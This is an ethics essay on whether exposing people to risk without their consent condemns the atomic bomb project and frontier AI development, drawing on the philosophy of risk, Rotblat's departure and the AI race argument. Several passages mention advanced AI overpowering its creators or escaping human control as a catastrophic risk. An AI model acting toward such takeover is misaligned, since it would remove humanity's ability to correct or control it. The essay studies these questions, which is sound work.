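# Consent of people exposed to the risks of the atomic bomb and of frontier AI

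## Risk, exposure and consent: the terms of the question

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy concerned with when one person may put another in danger. Most of its usual examples are small, such as a car on a public road or a factory chimney. The atomic bomb project of the 1940s and the development of frontier AI (the most capable AI models, built by a handful of companies) raise the same problem on a far larger scale. The people behind the bomb exposed others to grave danger, the people behind frontier AI may be doing so now, and neither group asked the people exposed. The question is whether that makes the projects wrong.

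The question of consent concerns four groups of people. The first is the civilians of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, on whom American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on 6 and 9 August 1945. The second is downwinders, people who lived where fallout from a nuclear test came down. They faced a slower danger, from the first test in New Mexico in July 1945 and from the tests in Nevada that began in 1951. The third is everyone alive when the bomb was being developed. In 1942 some of the physicists planning it feared for a while that an atomic explosion might cause atmospheric ignition, a runaway fusion of nitrogen in the air that would have killed everyone. The fourth is the people exposed to catastrophic AI risk, the chance that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers a large part or all of humanity. If that risk is real, it falls on the whole world, including people who have never used a chatbot.

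### Imposing a risk

To impose a risk on people is to expose them to a chance of harm they would not otherwise have faced. An exposed third party bears a risk without taking part in the activity that creates it. A rancher's child downwind of the bomb test was an exposed third party, whereas a physicist who handled plutonium at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, was a participant.

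In this picture one person acts and the other is entirely passive. Steigleder (2012) grants in *Risk and Rights* that this can be too simple, because the affected person also helps to bring about the exposure, if only by being in a certain place at a certain time. He keeps the picture anyway, because people often have every right to be where they are and the other party's conduct needs defending. He also uses "risk" for cases in which nobody knows the probability. That use covers both cases here, since nobody had odds as well defined as those of dice for the bomb igniting the atmosphere, and nobody has them for an AI catastrophe.

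Engineers usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) objects that this leaves out who is doing what to whom. He argues that people take risks, run them or impose them on others, and that it matters morally whether I risk my own life or yours to make my fortune. His entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a man who throws a brick from a high building at a person below with one who throws a brick without checking whether anyone is there. It is not obvious that any probability calculation can express the moral difference between them. The example also shows why the bombing of Hiroshima is hard to classify as a risk, since the crew were aiming at a city.

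Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, separates what looks like a single wrong into exposing people to a new or greater risk and causing the harm that results for a few of them. If the exposure is a wrong, it wrongs everyone exposed, including those who are never harmed. The 1942 worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere can be a moral problem only if exposure itself is a wrong, because the atmosphere did not ignite.

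### What valid consent requires

The most developed account of consent comes from medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent usually counts as valid when a competent adult has received full disclosure, understands it and agrees voluntarily. She must also really be able to refuse. A patient with no medical training can overrule any number of doctors about her own body, and a research participant can withdraw at any point.

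The conditions have some fine print, and a good part of it bears on bombs and AI models.

Courts have variously decided which facts must be disclosed by asking what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and what the particular patient would find pertinent. The purpose of disclosure is also disputed. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that it is mainly to stop the person who asks for consent from illegitimately controlling the answer, which they regard as a form of fraud. On their account, consent can survive some misunderstanding, but manipulating the information damages it. This makes official secrecy look worse than public ignorance alone.

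Many participants in drug trials misunderstand statistical risks even after hearing them explained in plain words. This undermines consent more than a gap in scientific knowledge does. Most bioethicists think a patient can validly agree to take a drug even if nobody knows its side effects because the science is young. By the same reasoning, a company that cannot quantify the danger of its AI models could in principle ask for valid consent, provided it admitted this.

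Consent is not voluntary if it is coerced. On the usual philosophical definition, one person coerces another by threatening to leave her much worse off than she is or ought to be if she refuses. Having only bad options is a harder case, but it does not seem to be enough on its own to invalidate consent. Some writers say that a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial does not consent voluntarily. But their view would wrongly imply that a rich patient whose only hope is a drug with miserable side effects cannot consent to taking it.

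The power to refuse is the hardest part of consent to apply outside medicine, because when people share a risk, a real power to refuse it is a power to stop the activity for everyone. A patient who refuses surgery stops only her own operation, but a woman who refuses fallout from a bomb test can avoid it only if the test does not take place.

### Substitutes for asking

Actual consent is permission that a person has given, knowing the risk and free to refuse. Because it is so hard to get from a large group, people look for substitutes.

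Tacit consent is consent inferred from conduct, such as using a product or staying in a place. A patient who sees the needle and silently holds out an arm consents in this way, because everyone knows what the gesture means and the patient could stop the injection by pulling the arm back. Living downwind of a test site has no such understood meaning, and residents have no comparable way to stop a test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* makes a related distinction between accepting a benefit and merely receiving it. Someone who makes a trip to draw water from a public well accepts the benefit. Nobody accepts national defence in that sense, because people receive it whether they want it or not. That argument is about whether citizens owe each other a duty of fair play, but it also applies to consent, because conduct that a person could hardly avoid is poor evidence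 that she has agreed to anything.

Hypothetical consent is the claim that a person would agree, or has good reason to agree, though nobody asked. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious patient, judging that she would have agreed had she been able to. The same reasoning is harder to justify when the person is awake. Hayenhjelm allows that a man may take his partner's umbrella in a downpour because he knows his partner would not mind. She then imagines a voter who has so far read about only one of two candidates and, for the moment, prefers that one. Nobody may cast her vote for her on the basis of that preference. Inferring someone's consent in this way takes from her the decision about when she knows enough to decide, which is a considerable loss when the risk is large and technical.

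Collective authorisation is approval of a risk by a legitimate public procedure, binding on those who disagree. It is not a weak form of consent, because an outvoted citizen has refused the risk but still bears it, so any authority the decision has over her must come from the procedure. People readily accept this in ordinary government. New traffic regulations can change accident rates on a large scale, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of public health, but hardly anyone thinks each citizen must agree to them first.

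### The problem of paralysis

Driving is the standard counterexample to the simplest rule about consent, which is that nobody may impose any risk on other people without their agreement.

The problem of paralysis is the objection that a right against all unconsented risk would forbid almost every action. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drive across town has one chance in a hundred million of killing a stranger, and that 50,000 strangers live there. Each stranger's average risk is one in five trillion, but under such a right the driver would still need permission from all 50,000, and from a visitor whose train arrives in ten minutes. A single refusal would forbid the trip. Hayenhjelm stresses that with many risky activities nobody can identify the person affected until the harm occurs, so the driver could not ask everyone even with unlimited time. Hansson extends the point to heating.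 You could veto my driving, I could veto your coal fire because of its smoke, and we would end up in what he calls "a society of stalemates".

Risks below some threshold could be exempted from the need for permission, but the American philosopher Robert Nozick saw in 1974 that such a threshold is hard to set. In the tradition of rights he was working in, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. Because that tradition sets no minimum size for harms that are certain, it has no obvious way to set a minimum probability for harms that are not. Regulators do use numerical thresholds. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a lethal risk too small to worry about are one in 100,000 and one in a million, with hardly any above one in 10,000. But these numbers were not derived from a theory of rights, and Hansson cautions that a level of risk is not acceptable just because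 people accept it.

Nozick suggested letting the driver go ahead without asking, as long as the driver commits to fully compensating anyone who gets hurt. Hayenhjelm doubts that this can work. Money offered in advance may tempt a person to agree, but it cannot replace her agreement, and a driver who plans to keep exposing people to risk can hardly offer it as an expression of regret. A person who is killed also cannot receive compensation.

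Hypothetical consent does not neatly settle the question either. John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their place in it. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest expected benefit, weighting each position by the chance of occupying it. Since the two disagreed about what people would choose, it is hard to see how a driver or a government could use the exercise to determine which risks everyone would accept.

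Hansson keeps the right but weakens it to a prima facie one. Each person has a right not to be exposed to risk by others unless something overrides it, so he has to say what can. For driving, he plausibly answers that reciprocity can. The people whom drivers endanger may drive too, and presumably all of them gain from the arrangement.

That answer also shows the limits of the driving example. The risk from a single trip is minute and roughly mutual, whereas sheep farmers in Utah imposed no comparable risk in return for the one they bore from nuclear tests. The problem of paralysis defeats the claim that every unconsented risk is wrong, but not the narrower claim that large, one-sided risks need consent. Anyone who cites it in defence of nuclear tests or frontier AI therefore also has to argue that those risks resemble driving, or that permission can be replaced by very high stakes, by a reason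 each exposed person has for accepting the risk, or by a public decision. But the narrower claim still gives every exposed person a veto, so when millions are exposed, a single stubborn person could block something that would save a great many lives.

### Three things "condemn" can mean

Even with the terms settled, the question of whether a lack of consent condemns a project is ambiguous. A firm might send a lorry full of explosives through a town. If an empty ring road is available, the trip is impermissible. If there is no other road and the cargo is urgently needed, the trip may be permissible, but the firm owes the residents something if the lorry blows up. If the trip is justified but the firm tells nobody, so that people stand at their windows to watch the smoke, the firm is at fault for how it carried out the trip.

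Steigleder borrows the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it, which helps with the first two cases. Someone who uses another person's property to save a life infringes the owner's right, but an infringement is a violation only if it is also inadmissible. Anyone who calls a project impermissible for lack of consent is therefore claiming that it violated the rights of the people it exposed.

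Those who permissibly infringe someone's right against risk can still have obligations to that person. Hansson insists in a footnote that the right is overridden and not cancelled, because a cancelled right would leave nothing to answer for. Hansson and Peterson (2001), in *Rights, risks, and residual obligations*, list what those who impose risks still owe: compensation, communication, improvement, a search for further knowledge and the right attitude. They hold that meeting these obligations is part of what makes the exposure acceptable. If so, when a government exposes people to a risk for a good reason but then neither informs nor compensates them, the exposure may no longer be permissible.

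When the state rightfully takes land for the public good through compulsory purchase, it pays the owner. But *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights* notes that the law rarely offers redress when the state rightfully overrides other rights. *Permissible Rights Infringements, Benefits, and Compensation* defends the view that those who benefit from the infringement have special duties to compensate the victim. Applied to a weapon that a government built for national defence, this view implies that the nation should pay the compensation.

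Payment may also fail to cover everything. If Olsson steals Anderson's bicycle, in Hayenhjelm's example, a new bicycle makes good the loss and does nothing about the theft. She thinks compensation can right a wrong, but only when it expresses regret and an intention not to do the same again. A cheque that arrives without any admission deals with the harm alone. (Some philosophers would say that a permissible act cannot wrong anyone, strictly speaking, and would talk only of a debt. The victim has a claim on either description.)

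The way a project was carried out can be the largest of the three faults. In 1995 a United States advisory committee on past radiation experiments on people concluded that the radiation had probably done less harm than the initial secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public (AIP, *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments*, 1995). People who object on this ground want warnings and honest answers, and those running the project could in principle have given both and still gone ahead.

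The way a project is carried out cannot always be judged separately from the project itself. The makers of the atomic bomb believed that it depended on secrecy. If warning the people who lived near the New Mexico test would have meant calling it off, then a critic cannot take the milder view that the silence was wrong but the test was acceptable.

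## The view that exposing people without their consent wrongs them

Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on his sleeping neighbour. He pulls the trigger, the chamber is empty, and the neighbour is unhurt and never learns of it. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, points out that the act still has the usual marks of a rights infringement. No amount of pleasure could justify it, a bystander could use force to prevent it, and the state could fairly punish it. If the man infringed one of the neighbour's rights, the obvious candidate is a right that other people not expose him to a risk of harm.

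Almost everyone would agree that the man wronged his neighbour, but philosophers have given quite different accounts of what he took from him.

### A wrong without an injury

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a person's rights as a border that nobody may cross without her permission, and asked why people should not be free to cross it if they compensated her in full afterwards. One reason he gave is that people fear some crossings, such as assault, even when they expect compensation. If the law allowed assault at a price, people who were never attacked would still live in fear, and no particular attacker would owe them anything for it. Risky acts are hard for a theory of this kind to handle because they only might cross the border. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, reports that Nozick himself found it difficult to see how a natural-rights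 theory could deal with them.

Fear explains part of what is wrong with exposing people to a known danger, but the sleeping neighbour felt no fear. Nozick could reply that everyone would be afraid if such games were legal. But that would be the public's complaint, and the neighbour seems to have one of his own. An account based on fear also has the awkward implication that people who keep a dangerous project secret spare everyone the only harm that counts.

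McCarthy argues that imposing a risk on people wrongs them by worsening their prospects. He holds that each of us has a right that others not impose any risk of harm on us, however small, and he measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. On this measure, a one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm is as bad for a person as a certain one-unit harm. Pulling the trigger therefore worsened the sleeping neighbour's prospects, even though the chamber turned out to be empty. McCarthy assumes that whether an act is permissible depends on its expected consequences rather than its actual ones, though he concedes that there is a lot to be said for the opposite view. He even drops the separate right not to be harmed, because he thinks knowingly harming someone is just imposing a risk with a probability of one.

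Like Hansson, McCarthy does not think the right is absolute. He thinks a person may infringe it if the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on whoever holds it. They should normally still ask the holder first, though they don't need the holder's consent. A government could therefore be entitled to run a dangerous test over people's objections and still do wrong by never asking them. But McCarthy thinks the duty to ask does not apply where asking would be unduly onerous, which can be partly because of the number of people exposed, so the excuse for not asking is strongest when a project endangers everyone.

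The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that a person exposed to a risk immediately loses safe options. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) explains his comparison between imposing a risk on someone and laying death traps in their way. A woman whose field contains traps has fewer safe ways across it, whether or not she ever steps on one. Oberdiek holds that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, so whoever lays the traps diminishes her autonomy. That person also acts as if he had the authority to decide which paths she may safely take.

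The comparison works less well for small risks, since most people would still call a path safe if it had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing them. But it does show that people have no way to avoid a danger to the whole world, which neither fear nor expected harm captures. If the atmosphere had caught fire, nobody could have avoided it the way a woman with traps in her field can avoid them by taking the road.

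### Living at someone else's discretion

In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets, and threw rocks at the cars. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his family complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of the trial. Maheshwari and Nyholm think existing accounts, including Oberdiek's, miss part of what is wrong here, which is that a company could decide how dangerous the family's street would be without having to answer to the family.

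Their idea comes from republican political philosophy, chiefly from Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with her choices at will and with impunity. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an order, but the slave can do as he likes only while the master allows it. On the domination account of risk, exposing people to danger wrongs them when their safety depends on such a power. Typically they cannot get away without great hardship and have no control over the decision. They are usually also the weaker party, although two drunk drivers on the same road can dominate each other. In the Arizona case, Google and Uber had moved their tests from states such as California, where the safety rules were stricter, and no procedure required anyone to consult the residents.

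On this account, a good outcome does not remove the wrong, because people were dependent before anyone knew the outcome and a good outcome does not show that they had any say in it. If frontier developers build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and it proves harmless, everyone alive will still have depended for survival on the judgement of a few companies. McCarthy's complaint does not depend on the outcome either, but it weakens as the risk falls. A master who is very unlikely to lose his temper is still a master, so lowering the risk does much less to answer a complaint about domination.

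Maheshwari and Nyholm think that compensation may leave people as dominated as before, and that they need a part in the decision or the means to contest it. This account may not support requiring each person's consent, because a real check on the powerful party might be enough to end the domination even if some of the people exposed still said no.

The account also seems to imply that people who throw a frisbee in a park do wrong. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination is one reason against an act, and that the benefits of frisbee or driving often outweigh it. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that dominating risks are likely to be impermissible whatever their benefits. If the benefits of frisbee can outweigh domination, a company with a valuable AI model can ask its critics to weigh the model's benefits too. Maheshwari and Nyholm also accept that the account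 does not readily cover infants, because Pettit's idea of freedom concerns adults. Infants are exposed to fallout and to catastrophic AI risk, and they are among the people with the most to lose.

### Three ways out of paralysis

A right against every unconsented risk faces the problem of paralysis. Two cases help test replies to this problem. In the first, from Smith, a woman makes toast, which creates a chance on the order of one in billions of starting a fire that kills her neighbour. In the second, which is invented, a laboratory switches on a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on earth. Each of the roughly eight billion people alive faces a one-in-a-million risk, and the expected number of deaths is about 8,000.

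Smith supposes, for argument's sake, that the right covers only risks above one in 500,000. The woman may then make her toast, but the laboratory may also switch on its machine without infringing anybody's right, since each person's risk is only half the limit. With a lower limit, the right would cover this machine's risk but not that of a slightly safer one. The limit of one in 500,000 also excludes the risk to a gunman's neighbour if the gunman picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. That risk is one in 600,000, but the game still looks outrageous.

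McCarthy also objects that such a limit takes no account of how many people are exposed. A man can tip a toxic chemical into a pond, exposing one neighbour to a one-in-100,000 risk of death, or into a river, exposing a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each. If the limit lies between those two risks, only tipping it into the pond infringes a right, although the expected number of deaths is 100,000 times as high if he uses the river.

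McCarthy would do without a limit and let a slight good justify a slight risk. That permits making toast, although Smith objects that letting a desire for toast outweigh a right trivializes rights. The machine is a harder case for McCarthy's view. He regards a Sunday drive for pleasure as clearly permissible even if it exposes a man who lives by the road to a one-in-a-million risk of death, and the machine exposes each person to the same risk. He can therefore object to the machine only if eight billion slight infringements add up to a grave one. He is inclined to think that infringements do add up, but he admits that the topic is notoriously unclear, and the machine's benefits would presumably add up too.

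Smith proposes a different measure of risk. He counts a harm as a high risk if it could result from the act without anything happening that calls for special explanation. If making toast leads to a neighbour's death, something unusual must be explained, such as faulty wiring or a fire that nobody put out. If Russian roulette kills the neighbour, no special explanation is needed, however many revolvers there were, because one of them had to contain the bullet. Smith thinks people have a right against risks that are high in this sense, so making toast is allowed and every version of roulette is forbidden. McCarthy had explained the difference by intention, since the gunman means to endanger someone and the woman making toast does not. Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken and who plays roulette on his neighbour because a third party has promised him toast for doing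 so. This man wants only toast, but Smith thinks he is hardly better than someone who plays for the thrill.

On Smith's measure, whether the machine infringes anyone's right depends on how it works. If it draws a number from one to a million and kills everyone on a one, it infringes everyone's right. If it would kill everyone only after several safeguards had each failed for some peculiar reason, it infringes nobody's, even though the odds are the same. Smith accepts a similar result for the river. Where fences and trespass laws keep people away from the water, he finds no infringement even if there is a 64 per cent chance that somebody will climb over and come to harm. He suggests that anyone who still objects should look for a reason other than individual rights. An obvious reason to object to the well-guarded machine is the size of the loss.

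The remaining reply is to permit risks on condition of compensation. McCarthy says the risk-taker could compensate either everyone exposed or only those who are harmed. He prefers the second in most cases, partly because it doesn't require anyone to know the probability of harm. This works well enough for the risk of starting a fire by making toast, provided the neighbour survives to be compensated. It wouldn't work if the machine killed everyone, because there would be nobody left to pay or receive compensation.

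That leaves paying everyone in advance. Suppose a life is worth $10 million. A one-in-a-million risk of death then costs $10 per person, or about $80 billion for everyone alive, which a rich government could afford. But calculating the payment requires knowing the probability of death, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it for advanced AI. The people exposed also would not have agreed to the price.

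### Russian roulette with everyone

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who wrote a standard textbook on AI, said in New Delhi in February 2026 that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). He called this a dereliction of duty, so he blames governments as well as the companies.

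One objection to the comparison goes back to Nozick. Smith reports that Nozick thought Russian roulette differed from mining or running trains because it has no value for society. Frontier AI would differ from roulette in the same way, since its developers promise new medicines and higher productivity. Smith is not convinced that social value explains the difference, because making toast would not become like roulette if toasters were rare. He thinks the difference depends on how a catastrophe would come about. Russell fears that companies will build systems that overpower their creators. If that is what normally happens when people use present methods to build something much more capable than themselves, it would need no special explanation, and the comparison holds even if the probability is low. If it would take a series of surprising failures, frontier AI is more like making toast, though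 with vastly more at stake. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about whether AI companies are infringing anyone's rights.

The philosopher Émile Torres comes closer to the domination account. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, published in Truthdig in September 2026, Torres called it "a form of tyranny" for AI companies to build, without people's permission, a technology they describe as unprecedentedly powerful. Torres imagines a fertiliser company announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop it, whereas AI executives have made more alarming statements about their own work and carried on. Torres also recalls that in 2016 Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of a governance board to which much of the world would elect representatives, but no such board appeared.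 Such a board would have been the kind of check that Maheshwari and Nyholm have in mind.

The charge of domination fits the AI companies fairly well, though not perfectly. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy noted on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that the US government banned a few models in 2026, so the companies do not act with complete impunity. But most of the people exposed live outside the United States, and its government does not answer to them either. It is less clear that the companies act at will. Russell believes that the head of each main company would like to "disarm" but that investors would remove anyone who did so alone. If he is right, no single executive decides whether the world runs the risk, although each still has a large say in what their own company builds.

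### Consent to the unpredictable

In *Despite Doomsday Warnings*, from April 2023, Yampolskiy described the spread of chatbots as "an experiment on 8 billion people" and said he did not think any of them had consented.

He has also argued that nobody could validly consent, because consent requires understanding what one is agreeing to and nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If he is right, a company could win every vote in a worldwide referendum and still lack valid consent. It would then be wrong to build a superintelligence at all, whether or not people were asked. On The Great Simplification, he also rejected a pause as insufficient and called for a permanent ban, though he argued there from the impossibility of control rather than from consent.

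It is reasonable to require that people understand what they consent to, but a person can understand a gamble without knowing how it will end. On the usual view, this is why patients can validly consent to drugs with unknown side effects. Someone who knows that an AI might kill everyone, and that nobody knows how likely this is, understands a good deal about the risk. Yampolskiy himself thinks that people without technical training have more common sense about the danger than the experts do.

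Yampolskiy's claim about prediction is also weaker than the argument needs. In 2023, he and the lawyer Tam Hunt argued that people could know what a superintelligence would do to achieve its goals only if they were as intelligent as it was. That claim is about particular actions, but a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can easily predict who will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Yampolskiy's paper *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) grants that "we are able to make some predictions about AIs we design". He also predicts very confidently that humans would be unable to control a superintelligence, and a company could tell the public about that prediction before asking for its consent.

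Even if nobody could consent, acting would not necessarily be wrong. Doctors, for example, treat unconscious patients on the basis of hypothetical consent alone. An argument for banning superintelligence because people cannot consent to it therefore needs a further premise about what people would want or how bad the result is likely to be.

The argument is more convincing if it rests on what people would be agreeing to rather than on how unpredictable it is. A volunteer in a drug trial can withdraw, and the worst she normally risks is her own death. Nobody could withdraw from a world with an uncontrolled superintelligence, and Yampolskiy thinks the result could be suffering worse than death. Anyone who accepted that risk would give up every later chance to refuse, and could do so only for themselves, not for neighbours who had not agreed or children too young to agree.

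## The view that high enough stakes justify exposing people without asking

People who defend dangerous projects usually say that too much is at stake to wait for everyone exposed to agree, and rarely claim that everyone has. This defence relies on the rule that a person may impose a risk when its expected benefit, summed over everyone, exceeds its expected harm and no alternative with less harm would suffice.

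The sum does not depend on who gets the benefit and who bears the harm. A weapons test expected to save 100 lives and kill 60 people passes the first half of the rule. If the same test at a more remote site would also save 100 lives but kill only 20 people, testing at the first site fails the second half.

The rule doesn't require consent, but consent can still be useful as evidence, because people often know their own interests better than officials do. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation of when to build superintelligence omits consent. He suspects that most people would reject the gamble it recommends. If he is right, asking them would have shown that the calculation was wrong about their interests. Consent also builds trust. If a town's officials seize people without explanation, the sick may stop reporting their symptoms.

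McCarthy thought that a government could override people's rights against risk but should normally ask them first. Under the expected-benefit rule, people have no such rights, and asking them is worthwhile only if their answer is worth the delay.

### Emergencies and sacrifices

The rule is most convincing in emergencies. Suppose a ship docks with a lethal infection aboard, and the port doctor keeps all 200 passengers on it for two weeks. This exposes the healthy passengers to a risk they could have escaped by leaving. Two of them will probably die as a result, but letting everyone off would probably kill fifty people in the port. Hardly anyone thinks the doctor needs the passengers' permission. Similarly, a fire chief may be right to blow up an undamaged house to make a firebreak, even if the owner is shouting at her to stop.

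The doctor and the fire chief must also meet the second half of the rule. If the port has 200 empty hotel rooms where the passengers could wait separately, the doctor should use those. If heavy rain is about to put the fire out, the chief should leave the house alone.

The standard objection is that the rule allows some people to be sacrificed for others. A surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy sixth for his organs, and the rule favours doing so because five lives outweigh one. Rawls argued that adding up gains and losses in this way treats many people as though they were one. A person may sensibly accept pain this year for better health next year, but the sixth patient gets nothing in return for his death.

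Defenders of the rule can reply that people would avoid hospitals if surgeons killed people this way, so the killing does more harm than good overall. But then the killing is wrong only if people find out about it. That is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to apply the rule to the atomic bomb, which its makers kept secret from almost everyone it endangered.

A more moderate version lets individual rights give way only when the stakes are very high. On this view, a surgeon may not kill one person to save five, but a fire chief may endanger one to save a town. This is probably closer to what most people believe, though it is hard to say how many lives must be at stake before a right gives way. The view also gives anyone who wants to override a right a motive to exaggerate the stakes.

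### The fear of a German bomb

The scientists who began work on the atomic bomb saw Germany as the emergency. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), a secret meeting in Germany had led directly to a secret nuclear project in the war office by the end of April 1939.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos from Britain, explained his reasoning in a 1985 article, which *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes. He had convinced himself that the Allies could stop Germany from using a bomb only by having one too and threatening to retaliate. He never envisaged using it, even against the Germans.

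The rule supports this reasoning quite well. A German monopoly on the bomb could have been disastrous, a bomb kept purely as a deterrent might never kill anyone, and no safer way of deterring Hitler was obvious. The feared risk of igniting the atmosphere also had to be weighed, and Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later recalled that there was a limit to how much of that risk he would accept.

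The German danger was smaller than it looked. Ord reports that the German programme probably never considered a bomb using fast neutrons, and one using slow neutrons would have fizzled. This does not count against the people who started the Allied project, because the rule is to judge a risk by the evidence available at the time. But the rule also requires them to keep looking at the evidence.

Rotblat's fear faded in stages. *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that he could see from the beginning that his presence "was not really justified", but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. In *Rotblat Account*, he says he reasoned that if the work was taking the Americans so long, the Germans were not going to get there first. Toward the end of 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project long before.

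Rotblat asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing him of being a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily refuted it, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren describes him in *Retrospective* as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

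Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the first atomic bomb was tested in New Mexico that July. The fear of a German bomb therefore cannot justify exposing people to fallout from the test or bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though it can justify starting the project and perhaps running whatever risk to the atmosphere the physicists saw in 1942.

Rotblat's colleagues most often told him that they stayed because they were curious whether their calculations would prove right. Some believed that the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these people were a minority and that most were content to let others decide how their work would be used. He also recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose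 was to subdue the Soviets.

Curiosity and careers count for almost nothing against the lives in a city. Ending a war sooner is at least the right kind of reason, but the calculation must now include Japanese civilians and leave out the people a German bomb might have killed. The alternatives to consider are now other ways to end the war with Japan.

An argument from necessity holds only while the necessity lasts, so someone has to keep checking that it does. Secrecy made this harder at Los Alamos. Once Rotblat had decided that the project had lost its purpose, he was not free to say so to colleagues who had joined for the same reason he had. This is one man's account, published forty years later, and those who stayed might have described their motives more kindly. He did not claim to be better than them, and admitted that he might behave the same way again.

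### The argument from a less careful rival

Frontier developers make a similar argument, but the rival they cite is a less careful company or China rather than Germany. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He said at a 2025 event, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that he and his cofounders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they felt its leaders were not taking seriously the need to build the technology the right way.

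Anthropic has now made this argument part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic is therefore relying on a forecast, as the physicists of 1939 did, and has the same duty to keep checking whether the forecast still holds.

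Governments make the argument too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Taken literally, this gives no weight to the harm. To apply the rule, Bessent would have to say how large a risk of catastrophe he would accept to stay ahead.

The German case differs because the Allies built their bomb in secret, and there is little reason to think that their work hurried the Germans. AI companies release their products in public, so rivals learn from each release what is possible, and investors learn what it might be worth. Amodei said that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, partly because it was not sure it wanted to "kick off a race".

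Suppose that a rival working alone would impose a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that a careful company enters the field and cuts the risk to 10 per cent. With eight billion people alive, expected deaths fall from 1.6 billion to 800 million. Everyone exposed is better off, although nobody asked them. If the company's entry instead speeds up the race and raises the risk to 22 per cent, expected deaths rise to 1.76 billion and everyone exposed is worse off.

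The entrant can cause the second result even if it is more careful than its rival. If whichever company finishes first imposes its own level of risk on the world, the total risk is the entrant's chance of finishing first times the risk from its system, plus the rival's chance times the risk from the rival's system.

| | Entrant's chance of winning | Risk if entrant wins | Risk if rival wins | Total risk |
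|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival alone | none | – | 20% | 20% |
| Entry helps | 2 in 3 | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Entry speeds the race | 1 in 3 | 16% | 25% | 22% |

In the last row, both companies have cut corners to win. The entrant is still the safer of the two, but the world would have been better off without it.

A company that does not know whether entering would help can weigh the two cases against each other. Entering lowers the risk by ten percentage points if it helps and raises it by two if it doesn't, so the rule favours entering whenever the chance of helping is better than one in six. The threshold is this low only because the bad case is so mild. If the race pushed the risk up to 35 per cent, the chance of helping would have to exceed 60 per cent.

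Even a company that meets this standard has shown only that it improves on its rival, not that a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone is acceptable. If each of four companies takes the other three as given, each may be able to argue that it adds little to the danger, and none takes responsibility for the total. Anthropic partly accepts this point, since its policy commits it to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds relatively little to the industry's total risk.

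Which case applies depends on whether and how soon the rival would have got there anyway, how much safer the entrant's system is, and how other companies react. The evidence on their reactions is mixed. Amodei said that other companies followed within months of Anthropic publishing the first responsible scaling policy (RSP). But in 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep its own risks acceptably low whatever its rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* expresses concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

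Some of Anthropic's staff doubt that the company is helping. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build systems that might be impossible to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, though he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

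Coxon's departure resembles Rotblat's, but his reasoning has to be different. Rotblat left because the rival had dropped out. Anthropic's rivals had not when Coxon left, so he has to argue either that Anthropic's participation makes the race worse or that some gambles are wrong whatever anyone else does.

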